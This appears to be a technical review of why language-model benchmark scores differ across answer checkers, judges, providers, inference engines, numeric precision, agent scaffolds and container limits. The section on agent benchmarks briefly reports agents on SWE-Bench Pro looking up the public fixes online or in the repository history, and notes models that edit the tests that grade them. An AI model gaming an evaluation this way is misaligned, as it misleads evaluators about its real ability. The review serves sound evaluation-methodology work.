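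| Stage | Model's answer | Old checker | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 7/9, in an ordinary sentence | Found nothing | 7/9 |
| Conversion | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | 0 | The whole equation |
| Comparison | 0.333333, where the reference is 1/3 | Different | Equal |
| Comparison | k = 1, where the reference is 1 | Different | Equal |

Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 models ever submitted. On average, a model gained 61 problems, or 4.66 points. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled, because these models usually put the answer in a LaTeX box that the old checker couldn't read. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. The top four places on the overall leaderboard stayed the same, but many other models moved, some by 200 places or more.

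The old scores measured whether a model could both solve a problem and copy a required sentence. *EuroLLM-22B* argues that minor formatting should count only in tests of instruction-following, which is reasonable for a score presented as mathematical ability. A company whose software reads the answers automatically may still want format errors to count, and it can report the share of unreadable answers separately, alongside the mathematics score.

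A more capable checker also has its own rules for which answers count as correct. For example, it may accept 0.333333 for 1/3, which is lenient if the problem asks for an exact value. The checker and its version are therefore part of the configuration.

### Running code against tests

For programming benchmarks, the harness runs the model's code against a set of tests. The usual metric, pass@1, is the share of problems the model solves in one attempt. Running the code removes doubt about what counts as correct, but the harness still has to separate the code from any text around it.

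Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *dQwen3.5*, checked their own setup against published scores for four diffusion language models, which fill in masked text in flexible order instead of writing strictly from left to right. Across 18 comparisons, the median difference was about 2 points. Two of the coding results were much further apart:

| Model and benchmark | Published | Rerun | Known differences in the published setup |
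|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B on HumanEval | 57.9 | 44.5 | Random sampling, no cutting at stop texts, separate clean-up tool |
| Dream-Coder-7B on MBPP | 75.9 | 62.4 | No few-shot examples, 378 problems instead of 500 |

HumanEval has 164 problems, so a gap of 13.4 points is about 22 problems. Xue and colleagues attribute the gaps to choices in generation and post-processing but did not test each choice. For MBPP, the choice of problems probably matters a good deal. On MBPP+, a version with stricter tests for which both teams used 378 problems, the rerun score was 3.5 points higher than the published one.

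The markers around the code also affected scores. MBPP's standard prompt in lm-eval-harness uses unusual markers for the beginning and end of a solution. Replacing them with an ordinary code block raised the score of one small model, dQwen3.5-0.8B, from 23.2 to 29.4 and lowered LLaDA-8B's from 40.6 to 39.2.

### Language models as judges

A judge model can score answers in any format. Hua and colleagues found that using one almost removed the effect of prompt templates on Gemma-2's ARC score. Judges are most reliable when they have a reference answer for comparison. In *EuroLLM-22B*, their scores consistently had a correlation above 0.96 with human scores. *BERT-as-a-Judge* proposes using a much smaller model as the judge to save computation.

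Many judges work without a reference and choose the better of two open-ended answers. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, present a library for such tests. By default, the judge scores answers A and B from 0 to 10, and the library converts the scores into a probability that B is better:

P(B is better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3 (s_B − s_A)))

If A scores 6 and B scores 8, the result is 0.65, and if they score the same, it is 0.5. The library can also show the judge each pair in both orders, because judges may favour an answer for its position.

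These verdicts agree only weakly with people's. Lushtaku and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa. If pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ the share expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

General-purpose judges with the library's default settings had a kappa between 0.11 and 0.17 against human votes. If there were only two verdicts, each equally common, a kappa of 0.17 would mean agreement on about 59% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers didn't do much better when they judged 200 instructions themselves, with a kappa of about 0.2.

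Errors on single pairs can partly cancel out when a judge ranks whole models. The rank correlations with human votes were between 0.67 and 0.78, but with only 20 models the confidence intervals were wide, for example 0.36 to 0.91. A judge's ranking is therefore weak evidence about models that rank close together.

Lushtaku and colleagues warn that their scores are not comparable with the published leaderboards for the same benchmarks, because they use a different judging prompt. Closed judges are also hard to hold constant, because their owners can update them without notice or withdraw them. OpenAI, for example, is withdrawing GPT-4o, which several of these benchmarks have used.

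### Several quantities called perplexity

Perplexity requires no answer extraction or judge, but two correct programs can report different values for the same model and text. Both sum −log P over all tokens in the text to get the total loss, divide it by a count, and take the exponential. The values can differ because one program may count tokens while another counts words or bytes.

Batzner and colleagues give an example from model compression, where researchers use perplexity to measure how much damage compression does. The script released with GPTQ, a compression method, counts tokens. EleutherAI's harness counts words or bytes. On the WikiText dataset, the results were:

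| Model | GPTQ script, per token | lm-eval-harness, per word |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |

Batzner and colleagues state that the total loss is the same in both columns. The logarithms of the two Llama-2 figures are 1.70 and 2.17, so the text must have about 2.17/1.70 = 1.28 tokens per word. An invented text with 1,280 tokens, 1,000 words, 5,500 bytes and a total loss of 2,174 reproduces both numbers:

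| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity per token | exp(2174 / 1280) | 5.47 |
| Perplexity per word | exp(2174 / 1000) | 8.79 |
| Perplexity per byte | exp(2174 / 5500) | 1.48 |
| Bits per byte | 2174 / (5500 × ln 2) | 0.57 |

Lower perplexity is better, so someone who took 5.47 from a paper and measured 8.79 on a compressed copy might conclude that compression had badly damaged the model, even if it had done no damage.

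Perplexity per token is also unsuitable for comparing models with different tokenizers. A tokenizer that splits text into more tokens spreads the same total loss over more of them, which lowers the perplexity per token. EleutherAI's harness reports perplexity per word and per byte because the number of words and bytes in a text does not depend on the tokenizer.

Even with the same unit, results depend on how the program splits long texts. Suppose a model can process 2,048 tokens at a time and a document has 4,500. EleutherAI's harness cuts the document into three pieces, and the model has to predict the start of each piece with almost no context, which raises the loss. Overlapping windows give most tokens more context, but advancing each window by 512 tokens instead of 2,048 requires up to four times as many model runs. Readers therefore need to know the unit, window length and step size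 before comparing perplexity figures.

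## How model access and inference software change scores

Two teams can use the same prompts and scoring rules and still get different scores, because a request passes through other software before the model answers it. An evaluator who runs an open model locally depends on an inference engine and the hardware. One who uses a paid API also depends on a provider, and often on an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers.

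| Stage | What it does | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Client library | Turns the harness's settings into a request | Which settings it sends, how often it retries, whether the model sees its earlier reasoning |
| Aggregator | Forwards the request to a provider | Which provider answers, which settings arrive |
| Provider | Hosts the model | Output limit, fixed or ignored settings, number precision, cut-off or empty replies |
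| Inference engine | Runs the model's weights | Extra prompt tokens, default sampling settings, order of calculations |
| Hardware | Does the arithmetic | Rounding |

Of these stages, Epoch AI considers the provider the largest source of variation, especially for open models.

### Programming interfaces

Most providers accept requests in the format of Chat Completions, OpenAI's older programming interface, so a harness can reach many models with the same code, but the format does not support every model's features. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* reports a 3% improvement on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, when reasoning models such as GPT-5 run through the newer Responses interface with the same prompt and setup. Epoch AI cites this as a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem version. OpenAI gives no underlying scores, so the figure could mean 3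 percentage points or 3% of the lower score.

The Chinese developer MiniMax (2025) reports a much larger difference for its M2 model, which reasons between tool calls. On tau-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer, M2 scored 87 when the software sent this reasoning back with each new request and 64 when the software dropped it. The gap was 12.6 points on BrowseComp, a web research test, and 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI describes the 23-point gap on tau-bench less specifically, as a difference between MiniMax's own interface and standard Chat Completions.

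The standard Chat Completions format has no way to return earlier reasoning to the model. MiniMax's version adds a field for it, but the harness still has to copy the reasoning into the next request. If it doesn't, an evaluator can use the recommended interface and still get a lower score. Benchmarks like GPQA-Diamond aren't affected, because the model answers each question in a single turn.

OpenAI found the same problem in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action and deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model scored 13.3% on the public games with this setup and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. OpenAI does not give separate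 scores for the two changes. Both companies sell access through the interfaces they recommend, so independent runs would strengthen the evidence.

Switching interfaces can also introduce mistakes. With the Responses API, a harness can refer to the previous reply instead of resending the whole conversation, but the top-level instructions do not carry over. A harness that sends its system message in those instructions only once would lose it after the first turn.

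The choice of API may change the reply even to a single-turn prompt. A commenter on *OpenAI Responses API changes models' behavior* reports that GPT-4o-mini answered one prompt with only a rejection tag through the Responses API, but with detailed reasoning and the tag through Chat Completions. A scorer that searches for the tag would treat both replies alike, but one that requires the tag to be the whole reply would recognise it only in the first.

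### Providers and aggregators

Epoch AI ran five open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, kept everything else the same, and averaged four runs. The models were gpt-oss-120B (at three levels of reasoning effort), GLM-4.6, Qwen3-235B and two versions of Kimi K2. The software retried a failed request up to three times and then counted the question as wrong. Scores differed between providers for every model, though by varying amounts. Epoch AI found these faults:

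| Fault | Where it occurred |
|---|---|
| Refused requests because of rate limits | Several providers, especially for GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter |
| Empty or cut-off replies below the token limit | AtlasCloud, Mancer, and Fireworks through OpenRouter |
| A lower output limit than advertised | SiliconFlow, Friendly, Cerebras |
| An output limit too low for the test | Novita, SiliconFlow and Cerebras for gpt-oss-120B, which needs more than 32,000 tokens |
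| Reasoning effort not passed on correctly | OpenRouter to Amazon Bedrock, so all three levels performed the same |
| No reply within ten minutes | A few requests |
| Endless repetition up to the token limit | Rare |

Epoch AI dropped providers from a test if their output limits were too low for it. The other faults could lower a score without changing the model's ability. Suppose a model would answer 80% of questions correctly, but 10% of requests still fail after the retries and are marked wrong. If the failures are unrelated to difficulty, the score is 72%.

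Leaving out the failed questions would restore the 80% in this example, but it can inflate a model's score. Harder questions tend to need longer answers, which are more likely to hit a time or token limit, so the remaining questions may be easier than the full set. The safest approach is to rerun failed requests until they succeed. Epoch AI does this for the scores on its public benchmarking page, except in extreme cases. It counted errors as failures here to test the providers.

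Providers were noticeably worse at serving GLM-4.6, a newer model, than at serving the established Qwen3. Epoch AI says this fits a pattern in which new models launch with bugs that developers fix over time. Evaluators want to publish scores soon after a release, when the bugs are most common.

Some providers also save memory by storing a model's weights with fewer bits, usually 8 or 4 instead of 16. *compar:IA* (2026), by the operators of the French government's model comparison site, warns that some providers, notably those reached through OpenRouter, may do this without saying so.

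*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services that host gpt-oss-120B. Their combined quality scores ranged from 73.8 to 78.6. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the six services with 8-bit or "Turbo" versions averaged 5.5 points less than the 13 that the paper classes as 16-bit. The exact figures need some caution because the paper gives the largest gap on another mathematics test as both 9.5 and 12.5 points.

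A provider may also refuse the settings an evaluator wants. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, traced many anomalous benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, its official service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 in thinking mode, so evaluators can't include the service in that mode when comparing models at temperature zero.

Using a single provider removes only part of the variation. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) had eight models classify the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos. They sent each sentence 100 times through OpenRouter at temperature zero, and 33 providers answered. The share of sentences that got the same label every time ranged from 26% to 92% across models. For five of the eight models, most of the variation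 was within providers rather than between them. When the researchers ran the same task on their own hardware, the results were perfectly reproducible.

### Inference engines

Running a model locally removes the provider but still leaves a choice of engine. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, compared five engines with Hugging Face's transformers library as a reference. They used the same GPU, 16-bit precision, greedy decoding and one request at a time, and applied the chat template themselves. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for two of their five models:

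| Engine | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 78.5% | 90.8% |
| vLLM | 78.3% | 90.5% |
| SGLang | 78.2% | 90.5% |
| llama.cpp | 78.2% | 90.5% |
| LMDeploy | 73.5% | 90.5% |
| Ollama | 61.9% | 90.8% |

The DeepSeek model had the largest gap in the experiment, 16.6 points, and most of it came from settings that users can correct. Ollama added a start token to the prompt even in its raw mode, and removing the token raised the score by 7.35 points. Ollama also applied a default repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens less likely if they have already appeared. This is a poor setting for mathematics because solutions have to repeat numbers, and turning it off raised the score by 11.67 points. The two gains add up to more than the gap, so they probably overlap.

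Testing the engines on Qwen3-4B alone would have missed both problems, because the model doesn't use a start token and the penalty had no overall effect on its score.

Smaller differences remained after Pape and colleagues corrected the defaults. Many engines save time by reusing calculations for the shared beginning of several prompts. Turning this off raised the DeepSeek model's GPQA-Diamond score by seven of 198 questions (3.54 points) on Ollama and lowered it by one question on llama.cpp. When two tokens tie for the highest score, transformers picks the one with the lower ID, while LMDeploy's choice depends on which parallel calculation finishes first. No numerical optimisation consistently raised or lowered benchmark scores.

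An engine may also need a matching version of the model's files. Kimi K2's tool calling on vLLM depended on the chat template, and vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* tells users to choose copies of the model with templates from after a particular update.

In August 2026, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, published a larger comparison with a crossed design. They tested every combination of three small models, five ways of running them, six benchmarks and four groups of generation settings. The baseline was a direct call to the transformers library. The alternatives were the library's own pipeline function, LangChain (which adds another layer on top of the pipeline), vLLM and Ollama. The table counts statistically significant differences from the baseline, out of 33 comparisons for each alternative:

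| Generation settings | Pipeline | LangChain | vLLM | Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, at most 256 tokens | 0 | 16 | 10 | 20 |
| Random sampling, same settings everywhere | 2 | 16 | 12 | 23 |
| Same 256-token limit, other settings at defaults | 17 | 15 | 19 | 23 |
| All settings at defaults | 19 | 18 | 22 | 27 |

Differences appeared in all four modes and were most common when each program used its own defaults. By default, vLLM stopped after 16 tokens and transformers after 20, while Ollama had no limit. Sixteen tokens are enough for an answer letter but would cut off most explanations.

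Some of the benchmarks have more than 10,000 questions, so even a small difference can be statistically significant. The average sizes under greedy decoding, in points on a 100-point scale, are more informative:

| Model | Pipeline | LangChain | vLLM | Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

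Masoudian and colleagues attribute LangChain's 4.9-point difference from the baseline on Llama to how it handles prompts, because it ran the same model on the same engine. They attribute Qwen's difference on vLLM to rounding, but a repetition penalty may explain it better. Their list of defaults shows a penalty of 1.1 for Qwen in transformers and none in vLLM, and their description of the greedy settings does not mention the penalty. The other two models have no penalty in either program, and their vLLM scores almost exactly matched the baseline.

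The variance between backends was 0.00074 under greedy decoding and 0.00190 with all default settings. Masoudian and colleagues attribute about 39% of the variation a typical user would see to the backend itself, and the rest to sampling and default settings. They caution that these causes can interact. The 39% would be too high if the greedy runs used different repetition penalties. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and their benchmarks did not include mathematics or code. Pape and colleagues tested models with up to 30 billion parameters, but neither experiment covers the largest models.

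### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

Even at temperature zero, rounding can change which token has the highest probability. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. BF16, a common 16-bit format for language models, has no value between 1 and 1.0078125. The table shows what happens to one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

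| Order | After the first addition | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 | about 0.0043 | 1.0078125 |
| (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 | 1 | 1 |

If the two small numbers are added to 1 one at a time, each is too small to change it. If they are added together first, their sum is just over half the distance from 1 to the next available value, so the result rounds up.

Running a language model involves many long sums. A GPU splits each sum into blocks and then combines the results. The split can depend on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size.

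A model's answers to the same prompt can change because the server processes requests in batches, whose size varies with other users' requests. Thinking Machines, quoted by Willison (2025), considers this a more important cause than the common explanation that parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order, because the usual calculations rarely include a step that depends on which part finishes first. The change looks random to the user, but the server would produce the same output if it received exactly the same batch again.

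Yuan and colleagues show how differences in token probabilities between runs can change a model's answer. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so greedy decoding picked "know". In another run, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked "have" instead, and every later token depended on that choice.

Longer answers are more likely to change because they have more tokens that could change. If each token had an independent chance q of changing, an answer of L tokens would stay the same with probability (1 − q)^L. With q at 1 in 10,000, a 100-token answer would stay the same 99% of the time and a 10,000-token answer 37% of the time.

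The 12 setups in Yuan and colleagues' experiment combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They repeated the experiment in BF16, in FP16 (a 16-bit format with finer steps) and in 32-bit FP32. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy on AIME'24 across the 12 setups, in percentage points:

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 |
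| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 |

The first two are reasoning models, which write much longer answers. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. The first model's greedy score varied about as much as the share of heads in 30 coin flips, which has a standard deviation of 9.1 points. On MATH-500, with 500 problems, no model's standard deviation exceeded 1.6 points. Rounding is therefore a serious problem for small, difficult tests with long answers but a minor one for the average score on larger tests.

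### Remedies and their limits

Using one engine version and writing out all the generation settings takes almost no effort and removes the largest differences that Pape and colleagues found. Among 2,257 conference papers that ran open models locally and published no code, only 36% named the engine. A shared engine can still affect models differently, as Ollama did with its extra start token, so Pape and colleagues recommend a second run on a reference implementation where possible.

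Averaging repeated runs with random sampling reduces the effect of rounding as well as sampling noise. When Yuan and colleagues averaged 16 runs of DeepSeek-Qwen on AIME'24 in BF16, the average had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six setups. With 64 runs, the standard deviation fell to 0.4 points, but this took four times as much computation.

Repeating a benchmark run does not reveal a wrong setting. Pape and colleagues ran each configuration with 12 random seeds, and the DeepSeek model's low GSM8K score on Ollama was the same with all 12. An evaluator who saw only those runs might mistake the result for an exact measurement.

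Higher precision makes small models' answers more consistent across setups. In FP32, only 2.2% of the DeepSeek-Qwen model's MATH-500 answers differed between setups, compared with more than 90% in BF16. FP32 takes about twice the memory and running time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast method stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers differed. Yuan and colleagues did not test models with more than 8 billion parameters.

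Batch-invariant code keeps the order of additions the same whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang's version slows inference by 34% on average, less than the Thinking Machines original. In one of the paper's tests, 50 trials of the same prompt produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode but always just one in deterministic mode. Setting a random seed for each request makes outputs reproducible above temperature zero too.

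When LMSYS released this mode, it did not guarantee identical results on more than two GPUs or support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. vLLM now also includes batch-invariant code, described in its *batch invariant* documentation. Such code can still give different results on different types of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) proposes ReproFuse, which restricts the arithmetic to standardised operations to make results identical across GPU types.

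LMSYS recommends deterministic mode for debugging, where identical answers are most useful. For estimating ability, repeated sampling is usually a better use of extra computing time, because identical answers do not make a score more accurate.

Before benchmarking an open model on another company's servers, evaluators can test the provider. Moonshot AI's public checking tool checks whether a service enforces the right settings, then tests how it handles images, long answers and tool calls to find particular faults. The full procedure, which also includes a coding test that Moonshot AI has not released, took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

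*Forty Questions* (2026) describes a much cheaper check that compares a service's one-word answers with stored profiles of known models and with the answers of other providers that claim to host the same model. Checking 104 services on OpenRouter cost $7.20, although eight could not be scored. The check can detect a service that behaves unlike the others, but not a low output limit or a fault that appears only in long answers.

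Both kinds of check need a reference for comparison. Epoch AI suggests that the developer's own service could be one, but notes that it often offers weaker data security, so evaluators may not want to send it private test questions.

Outsiders testing a closed model can't choose the inference engine, raise the precision or turn on batch-invariant code, and they have no copy of the weights to test against. The operators of the French site say they can't verify whether a reply comes from the model alone or from a system that adds routing, tools or other processing. Evaluators can repeat their runs and save the raw replies, date, exact model name and all settings. But if the score later changes by more than chance would explain, they still can't tell whether the company changed the model or the software around it. Pape and colleagues recommend treating such results as valid only for the time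 of the test.

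## How agent software and computing limits change scores

A multiple-choice question needs one reply from the model, but an agent benchmark sets tasks that take many steps, in which the model runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step. SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. The agent gets a project's code and a description of the bug and edits the files, and the evaluator then runs the project's tests to check the fix. The score depends on the model, the scaffold (the software around the model) and the computer that runs the agent's commands. Papers on agents often call the scaffold a harness, a word that evaluators also use for software such as lm-eval-harness.

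### What an agent benchmark adds to the configuration

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes one setup in full:

| Part of the setup | Epoch AI's choice |
|---|---|
| Scaffold | A simple loop in which the model takes one action, then sees the result |
| Tools | A command line and two kinds of file-editing tool |
| Instructions | The bug report, the tools, the token budget and a request not to modify the tests |
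| Token budget | 2 million new tokens and 20 million re-read from a cache, with a reminder after each turn |
| Container | A minimal Linux system with the software each project needs |
| Network access | None |
| Problems | 484 of the 500 |

A container is an isolated environment with its own files and programs. The evaluator creates it from a saved image, so every attempt starts from the same state.

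The request not to modify the tests can affect the score because the project's original tests are used to grade the solution. A model that renames a function and updates the tests to match may fail even if its code is sound.

Network access matters because the real fixes are public. An agent can find the repaired code online or in the project's stored history. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) recorded agents doing both on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the CAIS version hides the history and blocks GitHub, and warns that another public copy may lack these safeguards. Epoch AI also deletes the part of the history that comes after each bug report.

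Epoch AI leaves out 16 problems that do not run reliably on its machines. OpenAI used 477 problems for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Such omissions usually change scores very little. Leaving out Epoch's 16 problems would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

Evaluators also choose how many times an agent attempts each task and how to combine the results. If a model solves a task in 40% of attempts, its expected average score over five attempts is also 40%. A scaffold that made five independent attempts and always selected a correct one when there was one would succeed 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92% of the time. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) recommend looking at the single-attempt score because it is closer to what users of coding tools experience.

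### The same model in different scaffolds

Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most influential choice in setting up an agent benchmark. Switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI does not specify whether these are percentage points. If they are, 11% is about 55 of the benchmark's 500 bugs.

Agent software changes scores partly because models differ in how well they use particular tools. In Epoch AI's 2025 runs, some models often failed to call the scaffold's tools correctly, which ended the attempt. DeepSeek's R1-0528 solved 33% of the problems in that setup. DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless, which takes the model through fixed steps to find the fault, repair it and check the repair. Brand and Denain add that developers optimise their models for some scaffolds more than others.

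CAIS tested this on SWE-Bench Pro by running three versions of GPT-5.4 in two scaffolds: Terminus-2, which gives the model only a command line, and Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding agent.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex CLI | OpenAI's reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

On 731 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so chance could account for much of the largest model's 4-point gap, but not for gaps of 12 and 15 points.

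Public leaderboards cover more scaffolds with less control. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks such as installing and repairing software. Of the 20 models that appeared with at least three scaffolds, 14 varied by 10 points or more, and the median gap between best and worst was 13.6 points. Here are three examples:

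| Model | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% (Terminus 2) | 78.4% (SageAgent) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% (Claude Code) | 76.4% (Meta-Harness) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% (Gemini CLI) | 80.2% (TongAgents) |

Claude Code and Gemini CLI are the model developers' own products, so a developer's scaffold is not always the best one for its model. The entries may also differ in prompts, versions and budgets, and people who submit a scaffold have a reason to tune it to the benchmark. The gaps therefore probably overstate how much switching between two ordinary scaffolds would change a score.

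A larger scaffold doesn't necessarily help. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with mini-SWE-agent, which has roughly 100 lines of code, and 77.6% with the far more elaborate OpenHands. Scores for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across six scaffolds. These results fit Epoch AI's view that scaffolds matter most for weaker models, although Opus 4.5 has fewer published results.

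Nor does the same change always help. Batzner and colleagues compare two scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% ($412) | 42.2% ($332) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% ($169) | 77.8% ($87) |

Claude Code was cheaper for both models, but it raised accuracy for Opus 4.5 and lowered it for Opus 4.1. All the scores are multiples of 1/45, which suggests that the test had 45 tasks. If so, Opus 4.1 solved four fewer tasks with Claude Code, which could be chance because the standard error of the difference is more than 10 points. Opus 4.5 solved 16 more, which chance is unlikely to explain.

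The Opus 4.5 result also led the organisers to declare the benchmark solved. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that they published the CORE-Agent result, heard about the better scaffold the following week and spent three days checking it. According to the leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, they also corrected a few grading errors by hand before making the declaration.

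Scaffolds with equal accuracy can differ in running time and cost. On CocoaBench, another agent benchmark in Batzner and colleagues' data, GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% whether it used Codex or OpenClaw. Each task took 378 seconds and cost $0.70 with Codex, compared with 502 seconds and $1.00 with OpenClaw.

### Time and token limits

A slow scaffold solves fewer tasks before time runs out. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re switched OpenAI models from Codex to Terminus-2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and accuracy fell by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget for each task closed the gap, so they attribute the drop to the time limit rather than to what the models could do.

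On the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, timeouts could explain the score gap between two agent scaffolds running GPT-5.3-Codex, but not between two running Claude Opus 4.6. With GPT-5.3-Codex, Terminus 2 ran out of time on 20.7% of attempts and Mux on 8.1%. That 12.6-point difference is large enough to account for the whole 9.9-point gap between their scores. With Claude Opus 4.6, Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA both ran out of time on 18.2% of attempts but scored 62.9% and 74.7%, so something other than the number of timeouts must explain the difference.

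*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the research organisation METR, compares those two products with METR's own general-purpose scaffolds and finds little difference in time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. When METR bootstrapped the results, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples for Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5% for GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

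METR raised Claude Code's limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens to check whether the lower limit had hurt its performance, and the result barely changed. METR suggests that Claude Code and Codex may have done no better than its own agents because people normally use these products interactively, while METR's agents work alone. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered further help even though no user was present.

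Time limits can also make leaderboard entries incomparable. In September 2025, Terminal-Bench (2025) asked the makers of the OB-1 agent to resubmit their scores with the correct limits, and the agent ranked first again. The rules for Terminal-Bench 2.0 forbid entrants from changing the time, processor, memory or storage limits, but researchers can set their own limits in papers. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) kept the processor and memory limits of Terminal-Bench 2.1 but gave every attempt five hours, and compared its results with the official leaderboard.

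Evaluators must also decide what counts as a failure. *TerminalWorld* (2026) counts a run as a failure if the agent runs out of time, but as an error if the agent never started. Some agents would not install in some containers, so its evaluators repaired the installation scripts and reran those tasks.

### Memory and processor limits: Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on Google's cloud and found that its scores did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of container faults, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces the mismatch to differences in how the two systems applied the same resource figures.

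Container software has two settings for a resource such as memory: the guaranteed allocation, which it reserves for the container in advance, and the hard limit, above which it kills the container. Anthropic's system set both to the figure the task specified, so in a 2 GB task, a program that briefly needed 2.1 GB would end the attempt. The leaderboard's system let containers exceed their allocation temporarily.

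Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement (1×) to no upper limit, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. It gives these figures for three of them:

| Setting | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1× |
|---|---|---|
| 1× (allocation and limit both equal the task's figure) | 5.8% | |
| 3× headroom | 2.1% | No significant difference (p = 0.40) |
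| No upper limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Increasing memory from 1× to 3× mostly prevented crashes. The success rate hardly changed, because most of the agents that crashed at 1× were not on the way to a correct solution. Anthropic concludes that the test became more stable without becoming easier. A small effect on the success rate is still possible, since scores varied by almost 2 points across the moderate settings.

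Above 3×, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6. Even if every container that no longer crashed had solved its task, this would explain less than half of the gain. The rest must have come from attempts that would otherwise have failed without crashing. With more resources, agents could install large packages, start expensive processes and run test suites that need a lot of memory.

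A tight memory limit can favour models that choose methods using less memory. The task `bn-fit-modify`, for example, involves fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data science. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library and stay within the limit. A more generous limit lets both approaches succeed.

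Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction for its other models, though its size varied. It did not rigorously test other companies' models. It also ran 227 problems from SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources, ten times each. Raising the memory to five times the baseline raised the score by only 1.54 points.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the guaranteed allocation and the hard limit separately, and set them close enough together that scores at the two values differ only by noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a hard limit of three times the allocation was close enough. Anthropic also advises readers to doubt leads of less than 3 points on agent leaderboards unless the setups match. That threshold is based mainly on one benchmark, and the scaffold can change scores by much more than 3 points.

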